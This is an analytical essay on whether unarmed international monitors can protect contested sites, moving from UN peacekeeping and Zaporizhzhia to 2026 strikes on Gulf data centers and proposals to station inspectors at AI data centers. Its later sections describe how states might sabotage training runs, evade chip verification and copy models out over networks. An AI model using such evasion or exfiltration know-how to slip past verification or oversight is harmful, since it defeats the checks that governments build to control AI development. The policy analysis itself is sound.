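In *Beyond keeping peace*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2014) studied UN missions during wars, comparing the number of personnel with the number of battlefield deaths in every civil war in Africa from 1992 to 2011. They found that fewer people died in battle where the UN sent more armed troops, but found no such relationship for police or observers. Troops can stand between two armies or protect a road, which observers mostly can't do.

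The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because observers appear to help once the parties have decided to stop fighting but to do little before then. At Zaporizhzhia, the IAEA's local ceasefires have come closest to Fortna's conditions, because both governments had agreed to hold their fire around one piece of equipment and each wanted the other to do the same. Most of those truces lasted long enough for a repair, while Grossi's general appeals for restraint between them had little visible effect.

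The comparison is imperfect because both studies covered civil wars, many with much larger missions, and measured the course of a whole conflict instead of attacks on one building. The UN also doesn't send observers to places at random. If they mostly went where peace was already likely, the 81 percent figure would partly reflect the UN's choices, and if they went to harder cases, it would understate their effect. Still, it would be odd to expect five nuclear engineers in an ongoing war to achieve more than UN observers appear to have achieved in African civil wars.

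### The tripwire argument

Many people's intuition about monitors comes from a different arrangement, which strategists call a tripwire. A few foreigners protect a place because killing them would bring their country into the war. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in 1966, when about 7,000 American troops were stationed in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They could not have held the city against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he thought the United States could not stay out of the war if they did.

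Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, argue that the tripwire effect is much weaker than its reputation, and they doubt that a few deaths reliably produce a public demand for war. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Survey experiments have given mixed results. In one, Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had already died. But Musgrave and Ward's experiments, which tested the tripwire idea most directly, found effects that were small, limited to certain situations or absent.

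Their other objection is that an attacker may strike anyway if it can win quickly. Once it has overrun the small force and dug in, the other side has to decide whether to start a long war with heavy losses to reverse a defeat. They point out that North Korea did not invade South Korea in 1949, when a substantial American force was there, but did in 1950, when only a small one remained. This comparison has the same weakness as the blackout figures for Zaporizhzhia, because other things also changed in Korea between the two years.

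Soviet and East German archives suggest that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin, and internal discussions in 1961 did not mention invasion as an option. For decades people credited the garrison there with preventing an attack that, as far as the documents show, nobody intended. Something similar could be true at Zaporizhzhia, where the absence of a catastrophic strike on the reactors is little evidence that the monitors deterred one unless someone wanted to carry it out. Historians may one day learn whether anyone did by reading the Russian and Ukrainian orders.

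Other scholars view tripwires more favorably. A University of Chicago dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), argues that even a small force constrains the government that sends it, because nationalism makes its soldiers' deaths very hard to ignore. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) used data on American alliances since the Second World War and found that deterrence worked better when a larger share of American military strength was on the ally's own territory, and failed more often when more of that strength was stationed nearby. This supports the idea that being in the place itself matters. But the study measured military power, so it doesn't show that a token presence would be enough.

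### Why experts are not troops

Even if tripwires deter attacks in general, the IAEA mission would be hard to use as one. A tripwire requires a government that would fight, or at least retaliate in some painful way, if its people were killed. The monitors come from many countries and work for an agency with no army. If a drone killed an expert from a small neutral country, that country's foreign ministry would protest, but a Russian or Ukrainian commander could expect, almost certainly correctly, that no one would go to war over it.

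Drawing monitors from many countries has some value, because an attack might offend several governments at once, including some friendly to the attacker. But it also means no single government has promised to respond. The Russians at Bushehr were civilians too, so they differed from the monitors mainly in the state behind them and its ability to bargain with the attacker.

Troops can also defend a gate, shoot down a drone or slow an advance, while the monitors can only take shelter and record what they heard. The Berlin garrison did not need Soviet permission to stay, but Russia could empty the IAEA's office at Zaporizhzhia without hurting anyone by letting the current team leave and refusing to admit the next.

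## Proposals to station inspectors at AI data centers, 2025 to 2026

### Attacks on data centers in the 2026 war

During the war that drove most of the Russian staff out of Bushehr, Iranian drones also damaged three data centers in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. The data centers belong to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the attack the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

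Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Iran's revenge*. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Banks and payment services had outages, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

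*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers between them by early August, including one in Iran. Iran fired missiles at Amazon's Bahrain site on 21 July and said it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon had reported damage there in early March, but CNN dates the first attack to 30 April, perhaps because it did not count a drone that only landed nearby. In September Amazon still could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

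Iran's stated reason had some basis, since Amazon shares a $9 billion US military cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Andrew Reddie, who teaches public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that a data center can hold both military and commercial data. An attacker can therefore argue that the building is a lawful target, and data centers are not among the sites that Article 56 specially protects.

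Data centers are also hard to defend. Their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, and an insurance executive told CNN that not much can be done to harden what are basically giant warehouses against bombs and drones. Cloud companies rely on spare capacity instead, so that other data centers take over when one fails. This works well for a bank's website, but it would help much less if a company had put most of its best chips in one place to train a single AI model.

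Iran was trying to hurt the Gulf economies and the US military, and nobody has reported that it wanted to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI. But strategists had been arguing for a year that states might attack data centers for that reason.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They consider a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. That state might dominate every other country if it keeps control of the AI, or the AI might threaten everyone if it loses control. Its rivals' survival is at stake in both cases, so they will act rather than wait.

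Rivals can interfere by covertly spoiling a training run, or by hacking or physically destroying the equipment. The three argue that if every government knows this, none will dare to bid openly for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

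Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND, one of the more serious critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, because superintelligence would arrive in many small steps. He thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and one of them might attack by mistake.

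His point about targets depends on how companies build AI. If a country trains its best models in a few enormous data centers, an attacker may need to hit only those buildings. The point about thresholds is harder to answer, and others have made versions of it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the three authors admit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats good visibility as a condition of stability. It adds that security would, awkwardly, have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see in and do damage.

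A company that protects itself well could therefore make things worse. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if hackers and saboteurs can no longer get in, only the threat of a missile strike is left, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable.

Inspectors could provide some of the visibility that this kind of deterrence lacks. But most of the people who have worked out what inspectors might do at a data center began by asking how governments could check each other's compliance with a treaty that limits AI.

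### Monitors at the gate

Several of the proposals borrow from the missile treaties of the late Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but the Soviet factory at Votkinsk kept making a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. American monitors moved in next to the factory to check what came out, and Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah.

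*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how this technique, called perimeter and portal monitoring, worked. Thirty monitors lived near the site and kept watch continuously without entering the factory. Anything large enough to hold a missile could leave only through a few agreed gates, with advance notice, and the monitors measured it there and X-rayed it if necessary. A fence with sensors, or cameras with motion detectors and lights, would reveal anyone taking a missile out another way.

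START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also protected the hosts by letting them escort inspectors throughout a visit, control their travel and check their equipment, as long as this did not interfere with the inspection.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose the same method for AI chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Each government would declare which data centers hold such chips, and international inspectors would visit, count the chips and check a random sample against a register. The host and the inspectors would then jointly monitor the fences and gates so that nobody could secretly remove the chips. Ordinary data center fences and cameras are probably sufficient if both sides can monitor them, and Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in less than two years.

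Monitoring the gate would work less well at a data center than at a missile factory, because missiles have to leave by road or rail, while a data center's most valuable contents, its AI models, can be copied out over the network. Monitors at the gate would catch a truckload of chips but would miss a copied model unless someone also monitored the network traffic, which Scher and Thiergart think may be desirable. Gate monitors also wouldn't learn what the chips were computing. Knowing what happened inside mattered less at Votkinsk, where the treaty restricted the missiles themselves, which were too big to hide.

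They also could not detect undeclared data centers. Satellite images can show large buildings and waste heat, but it is hard to tell from them whether a data center is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed tracking the chips, starting at the fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. When they wrote, millions of these chips were already in use, and there was no central record of their locations.

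### Inspectors inside

Inside the building, Scher and Thiergart's inspectors would probably install their own cameras facing the chips, to show that nobody added, removed or altered any. They could also compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts, so a large hidden stock would be noticeable. A mixture of old and new chips makes this comparison much less reliable.

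*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes visiting inspectors from those permanently stationed at a data center. Either kind could read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs, but only permanently stationed inspectors would have much chance of catching someone tampering with the hardware.

Inspectors already work alongside sensitive equipment at American nuclear power plants, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted resident inspectors since the late 1970s. They have offices on the site and can walk around it freely, and their agency can order a reactor to shut down. Their authority comes from the government of the country where they work. A foreign inspector in a Chinese or American data center would have only the access and powers that the treaty provided.

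The most demanding plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

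The seemingly strict limit of 16 H100 chips reflects how long a forbidden run would take on so few. An H100 at about half its top speed does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned amount of computation. Anyone trying to hide such a run would have to wait that long or combine many small groups of chips.

Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for them. They would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, but they would have trouble detecting research into better ones. Such research has cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, so after three years a run about 27 times smaller could produce an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research too, relying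 on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to find out who was still doing it.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Counting chips is much easier than knowing what they compute. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking computing time the way an accountant tracks money. The data center would keep a record of every job. Inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. They would then add up the verified hours to see whether the unverified hours were enough for a forbidden run.

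To rule out a single forbidden run, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a data center's computing. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At the speed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or less than 4 percent of the total, so inspectors would have to verify more than 96 percent of what the chips did that month. But the host would not want to show them its code or its customers' data.

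Slowing the connections between chips might avoid some of this. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only very slow links to everything else. The groups could then run existing models but could not efficiently train a large new one together. Scher and Thiergart like this idea because inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code.

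In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to check the computing itself without exposing secrets. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | A host or supplier might tamper with them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
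| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, which should match the declared jobs | The analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
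| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Most of this would probably need few resident inspectors. Technicians would have to install the taps and sensors and make sure nobody interfered with them, and interviewers could visit. The six layers cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they could all miss a smaller violation.

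The three hardware layers would be the most precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve many problems. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but they could also fail, because an engineer who fears the government is no more likely to speak freely than the operators at Zaporizhzhia were in front of guards.

### Who would send them

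The proposals also differ on who the inspectors would work for. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would run the executive council and could each do their own checks, because neither would trust the other or an international body to do the checking alone.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA and built up in five phases. The first two involve testing the most advanced models and developing a network among the national institutes that test them. Governments would then use international AI summits to develop safeguards, and the agency would begin monitoring compliance. Trial audits and inspections of data centers would come only in the fifth phase. The reward for taking part would be access to the best AI chips, which only countries with agency-certified regulation could import.

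For audits within a country, Belfield mentions a check that requires very little access. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with something its owner hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. That would reassure companies worried about their secrets, but it would not reveal a dangerous project that its owner had declared as something else. Inspectors might later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

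Belfield expected the phases to take years or decades. Their order is sensible, because governments that already test models together have less to lose from a trial inspection than governments starting from nothing. His plan relied partly on a US executive order that made companies report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By December 2026 no government appears to have agreed to let international inspectors work at its AI data centers. The network of national AI institutes that Belfield wanted to build on existed when he wrote, and its members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Its members test models, which they can do without counting chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They suggested starting with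 transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Compliance and protection

In all these plans, the inspectors monitor the host. Scher and Thiergart assume that the government being inspected may spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they design the fences, cameras and chip counts to detect this. For them, data center security means preventing the theft of chips and AI models.

Protecting a data center from another country's drones would require a different kind of inspector, one who recorded attacks and perhaps made attackers hesitate by being there. Nobody seems to have proposed stationing inspectors at AI data centers for that purpose. The closest proposal is Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's progress in AI. He would support the promise with better intelligence and with defenses such as hiding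 and dispersing equipment, hardening buildings and shooting down incoming weapons, but he does not suggest stationing anyone at the sites.

His advice also conflicts with what the inspectors would need. Scher and Thiergart want governments to gather their chips in a few places so they are easier to count and guard. Gathering the chips would also make them easier to bomb, and the register would give a rival their addresses.

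Under the draft treaty, an inspector's report could even lead to an attack. Coalition members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, but if those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The inspectors would be there partly to find out whether a project warranted these measures.

Verification could still protect a site indirectly. If Washington were considering a strike because it feared a secret training run in China, a clean report from inspectors it trusted would remove that reason. Inspections help only if the attacker trusts the inspectors and is worried about what they inspected. They would not have protected Amazon's data center in Bahrain, because Iran objected to Amazon's work for the US military, which was not secret.

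## What monitors could protect at a contested AI data center

### A one-gigawatt site under threat

On 30 November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack US-linked data centers in the Middle East if the United States struck Iran again. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he told CNN (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

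One likely target is the AI campus that the United Arab Emirates and several American companies are building near Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a planned 5-gigawatt project whose first phase, Stargate UAE, will use 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and mapped its location, which was not public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

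The Abu Dhabi campus is a useful model for a hypothetical case, though nobody appears to have suggested sending international monitors there. Suppose a rival has publicly threatened to disable a host state's 1-gigawatt data center for training AI models. The host invites an international agency to station five unarmed people there, with the same powers as the IAEA's experts at Zaporizhzhia. The size and cost of the site come from Reuters. How such a team would fare is inference, because no international team has worked at a data center under threat.

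The mission would be easier to set up in this case because the host is the undisputed owner, and nobody would have to argue for months about whose permission the monitors need. But it would be much less likely to succeed, because the rival wants the site to stop working, whereas Russia and Ukraine both say they want the reactors to survive. A damaged data center also releases no radiation, so third states have less reason to protect it.

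### The five principles, rewritten

Grossi wrote his principles for a plant threatened by shells and saboteurs. A data center also faces attacks that arrive through its network cables, and a rival may object to what its computers do. A version for the hypothetical site might read:

1. No one should attack the site or attack from it, with weapons or by hacking. This applies in particular to the computer halls, the power and cooling equipment, and the staff.
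2. No one should base troops or weapons there, apart from guards and air defenses, or use its computers for military operations.
3. No one should put its electricity, cooling or network connections at risk, and both states should let crews repair them.
4. The operator should protect the chips, software and models from sabotage and theft, and no state should attempt either.
5. No one should undermine these rules, for instance by obstructing the monitors, tampering with their instruments or blocking their replacements.

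The monitors could easily observe some breaches. They would hear a missile hit the building (principle 1) and know within seconds that the power had failed (principle 3), though they might not learn why. They would also know immediately if a guard kept them out of a hall (principle 5), which is why the new text spells out what Grossi's fifth principle left vague.

Monitors would probably miss a hacking operation run from the site, because from the corridor it looks like any other computing job. Under principle 4, they might see a smashed cooling pump, but they could not observe most thefts, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

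The second principle needed the largest change. Iran said it attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain because of Amazon's work for the US military, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise faults Washington for giving the Gulf's data centers a military use. A rule against tanks and rocket launchers would not address that complaint. To check a ban on military computing, monitors would have to learn whose jobs the chips were running, and few customers, armies least of all, would agree to that.

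The exception for air defenses is also awkward. Reuters reports that the UAE's planners are adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to their design. A complete ban on weapons would therefore remove some of the site's best protection. To apply an exception, the monitors would need someone who can tell an interceptor from a missile meant for attack. The IAEA's nuclear specialists were not hired for that skill. Rules about the site would also not cover a nearby air base.

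### Four kinds of attack

The table shows what the five monitors could do about each kind of attack. Its last column separates what has happened somewhere from what is only likely.

| Attack | As witnesses | As deterrents | As brokers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on the building | Could confirm the damage but rarely say who fired | Weak; no use against an attacker who claims the strike | Might arrange a pause to rescue people and fight fires | Witness role documented at Zaporizhzhia; the rest inferred |
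| Strike on the power supply | Would record the outage; need to visit substations to find the cause | Very weak, because the target is far from the monitors | Could arrange repairs only if the rival accepts that the site will run again | Witness and broker roles documented at Zaporizhzhia; the rest inferred |
| Cyber intrusion | Could see that machines had stopped; need logs to tell an attack from a fault | Almost none | Could pass technical facts between governments to head off a mistaken reprisal | Inference |
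| Theft or sabotage by an insider | Could see damaged hardware; would miss a copied model unless they watched the network | Might worry an employee, hardly a foreign state | Almost none | Inference, though the monitoring methods come from published proposals |

Monitors are good at confirming damage to a building, but a data center's operator can usually report that itself. Amazon did so in March 2026, and Iran confirmed that it had targeted the company's sites, according to Tom's Hardware. A neutral witness would have added little. Monitors would be more useful if the rival denied a strike or the host blamed the rival for an ordinary fire.

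Attacking data centers already carries political risks. Stephen N R (2026) argues in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that striking civilian technology would risk widening the conflict, harm Iran's relations with its neighbors and invite international pressure. Iran attacked anyway, in March and again in July. Five foreign monitors on the site would increase the political risks a little, but surely not enough to deter a government that thought its survival depended on stopping the project.

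**The power supply.** A 1-gigawatt data center needs far more electricity than the pumps at a shut-down nuclear plant. A good diesel generator burns about 200 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the data center would burn about 200 tonnes an hour. The 100 tonnes that Zaporizhzhia received in December would last half an hour. So the operator could hardly train a model on diesel through a long outage.

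A blackout at a data center would not cause a meltdown, however. Companies save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they would lose only the work done since the last copy and the time until the power came back. If $30 billion worth of buildings and chips is useful for five years, each idle day wastes about $16 million. The IAEA took 10 to 73 days to arrange the local ceasefires at Zaporizhzhia whose delays are known. Delays that long would cost the data center's owners about $160 million to $1.2 billion.

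Russia and Ukraine agreed to nine repair truces because neither wanted the fuel to overheat. A data center's owners would want a repair truce quickly, but a rival that wants the chips idle would gain nothing from one, so the host would have to offer something in return. The host might let inspectors examine the site before it restarts, which would at least give the rival a reason to negotiate.

Finding the cause of an outage is also harder than recording it. Zaporizhzhia lost all outside power for almost four hours on 4 July 2025. The IAEA learned why on 1 August, when its staff visited a substation on the Ukrainian side. Debris from an intercepted drone had triggered a protection system, which disconnected all the substation's 750-kilovolt lines. The visit did not establish whether anyone had aimed at the substation. Monitors confined to the plant could not have found the cause, so the team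 at a data center would need access to the host's substations as well as the site.

**Cyber intrusion.** An intruder could delay a project by making small changes to the code or training data. The changes could produce a worse model, and the engineers might spend weeks looking for their own mistake. Monitors with a power meter would notice if the whole site stopped, but not if the work was slowly being corrupted. Their presence would not deter the hackers either, who could work from another continent without any risk of killing someone.

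Monitors might still help in a crisis. If a training run collapsed the day after a threat, the host could easily assume sabotage and retaliate. A neutral engineer could help prevent this by showing that a cooling pump had failed. But the finding would have to come within hours, and the IAEA took four weeks to explain the July blackout.

The monitors' own equipment could also give hackers a way in. Baker and colleagues want extensive vetting and strict limits for any device that taps the network between AI chips. The same precautions would apply to a protective mission, and using fewer devices would leave it with less to defend.

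**Theft and insider sabotage.** A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. A thief could carry that out on a drive smaller than a phone, or copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection in about 13 minutes. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, and monitors could check that limit without reading the traffic. Scher and Thiergart recommend strong security to keep models from leaving a data center, although their purpose is to let governments monitor every copy in use. A traffic limit would work better at a site that only trains models than at one that also serves millions of users.

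Monitors could do little to stop an engineer who seemed loyal but had a reason to sabotage equipment. They might hear about such a person if staff trusted them and could talk to them alone, which has not always been possible at Zaporizhzhia. The monitors would also be five more people with access to the building, and the host's security service would reasonably wonder whether one of them was a spy.

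### What such a mission would need

The Zaporizhzhia mission has had limited **consent**. Both governments let it work, but neither formally promised to follow the five principles. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly went further than the IAEA's Board by voting for a resolution that, as the IAEA has noted, called on all parties to the war to implement the principles fully. The resolution was still only a request from other countries and did not amount to a promise from either army.

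Monitors would need the host's consent to enter the data center, but their safety would depend more on the rival's consent. That consent would be hard to get just after the rival had threatened the site. The two governments would be more likely to agree before a crisis, and on reciprocal terms that also placed monitors at the rival's data centers. Each side would then have something to lose by attacking. No similar arrangement was available at Zaporizhzhia, where there was only one plant to protect.

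**Safe rotation** would probably be easier than at Zaporizhzhia, because these monitors could fly to the host's capital and drive to the data center without crossing a front line. Both governments should still agree on the route, a maximum length of stay and a way out in wartime, since the host might close its airports when the monitors most needed to leave.

Monitors at Zaporizhzhia have persistently lacked free access. In the summer of 2025 the IAEA's experts could visit the reactor halls and control rooms, but they could not enter the western part of any turbine hall, the smaller switchyard or the central warehouse, which had been closed to them since July 2024. The plant gave no safety or security reason for closing the turbine halls. The IAEA told its Board that such restrictions limited its ability to judge whether everyone was observing all five principles. A closed hall at a data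 center would do similar harm, because a suspicious rival would assume that the forbidden work was being done there.

The IAEA experts at Zaporizhzhia measure radiation themselves but have no equipment that could trace a drone. A protective mission would need outward-facing cameras, microphones and perhaps radar to record the direction a weapon came from. The host would worry that these recordings would also reveal the positions of its air defenses. One compromise might be to seal the recordings, with both governments agreeing to open them only after an attack.

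**Authority to name an attacker** would be of little use without those recordings, as Grossi's caution about the drone strikes shows. With the recordings, the agency could commit in advance to a standard of proof and a deadline. A panel in another country should make the finding, so that it is harder for either government to influence it by threatening to expel the resident monitors. Some pressure would remain, because an angry host could still expel them afterward.

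Even if a mission met all these conditions, it would mostly help against a rival that wanted to keep its attack secret, and it would not change what the rival feared about the project.

### Inspections that remove a reason to attack

Monitors might change that by checking what the host is doing. A key aim of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted to postpone superintelligence is to assure every member that the others have no secret AI projects. Such assurance could protect a site if the host's rival feared it housed a secret project.

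A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the site is conducting a forbidden training run, and would attack if it put the chance above 10 percent. The two governments let in inspectors who would detect a real violation 90 percent of the time and falsely report a violation in 5 percent of cases where there is none.

If the inspectors find nothing, the rival's estimate should fall to about 4 percent, and the rival has no reason to attack. With weaker inspectors, who catch only half of real violations, a clean report lowers the estimate only to 18 percent, and the rival still attacks. Access therefore matters more here than it does for recording damage, because a team that sees only half the site might not protect any of it.

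If the better inspectors report a violation, the estimate jumps to about 89 percent, which gives the rival a much stronger case for a strike than it had before they came. An honest inspection system can't avoid this, because a clean report reassures people only if a bad one was possible. The host and the rival would need an agreed procedure for the days after a bad report, giving the host time to explain or shut down the run before anyone acted on the report.

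Rezaei wanted to prevent American strikes on Iran, so no finding about the chips would have addressed his concern. Inspections could even backfire if the rival feared the host's permitted work. If inspectors accurately reported that the host was following every rule and was about to train the best model in the world, the rival might attack sooner.

Inspectors would also collect information that could help an attacker choose a target and a date, such as which hall holds the newest chips, which transformer would take a year to replace and when a long computing run is due to finish. Revealing a site's location would matter less, since Iran had apparently found the Abu Dhabi site without any inspectors. At Zaporizhzhia, the IAEA regularly announces how many power lines still work and roughly how long the diesel will last. Repair negotiators need those facts, but they could also help someone planning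 to cut the last line. There is no public evidence that either army has used them that way.

The agency could reduce this risk by publishing only its conclusions, such as whether the declared chips were present, and keeping floor plans and schedules confidential. But a rival that does not trust the agency will ask for the underlying evidence before it believes a clean report, and the more it sees, the more it learns about how to attack. If the rival's own nationals are on the inspection team, they will have seen the building anyway.

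### Objections to protective monitors

Monitors might **shield a dangerous project**. If the rival is right that the host is about to build something neither of them can control, making the site harder to attack would be bad for everyone. The agency should probably protect the site only while the host follows agreed limits. But withdrawing the monitors after a violation would look like permission to bomb the building, so officials would be reluctant to report one. It would help to have one body check compliance and another protect the site. For verification tools that could also enforce rules, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The same safeguard would make sense for withdrawing the monitors.

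A related worry is that the mission would legitimize whoever holds the site. This would matter most in occupied territory, or where a government had seized a foreign company's data center. The IAEA never recognized Russia's claim to Zaporizhzhia, but Russia publicized the visits anyway. A host with a risky AI project would no doubt publicize its monitors too.

The next objection is that inspections could expose secrets, and Belfield gives two precedents for it. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements, and the early agreements in the 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest groups of AI chips and designing the inspections to protect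 commercial information.

Monitors who only record attacks can avoid seeing many of the data center's secrets, because they mostly need to see the fence, the power equipment and the damage. But they would learn nothing about the computing, which is what worries the rival. Baker and colleagues note that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That rule is sensible for catching violators, but it would also cast suspicion on an honest company that refused access to protect its designs.

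Perhaps the most practical objection is that **the work can also move**. A reactor stays in one place, but AI training may not have to. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one. Owners have reasons to spread out even when they have no treaty to evade. According to four of Reuters' sources, the Abu Dhabi campus will now probably become a network of sites across the UAE, some of them underground. That would protect the host's AI project better than any team of monitors could, but it would also make the project harder to monitor.

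By late August 2025, IAEA teams had spent 474 person-months at Ukraine's five nuclear sites, an average of about 13 people at a time over three years. Keeping five monitors at each of 20 data centers would take 100 people at a time, nearly eight times as many, and all of them would need to understand chips, networks and explosions. The agency would have to choose a few sites to monitor, and the rival could attack the others.

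Finally, the monitors could become **hostages or human shields**. A government could hold them there just by delaying their departure, as Ukraine accused Russia of doing at Zaporizhzhia. A host that expected a strike would have a clear reason to do this, and might move their office next to the most valuable hall. The agency could insist on choosing where its staff sleep, hire only volunteers and keep the right to leave at any time.

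Those protections would weaken the mission in another way. If the monitors sleep ten kilometers away and leave when the danger rises, the rival can wait until they have gone before it strikes. Monitors who stay could deter a strike because the rival doesn't want to kill them, but they would then be human shields, although they had agreed to it. Before sending anyone, the agency would have to decide which role it wanted the monitors to take and tell them.
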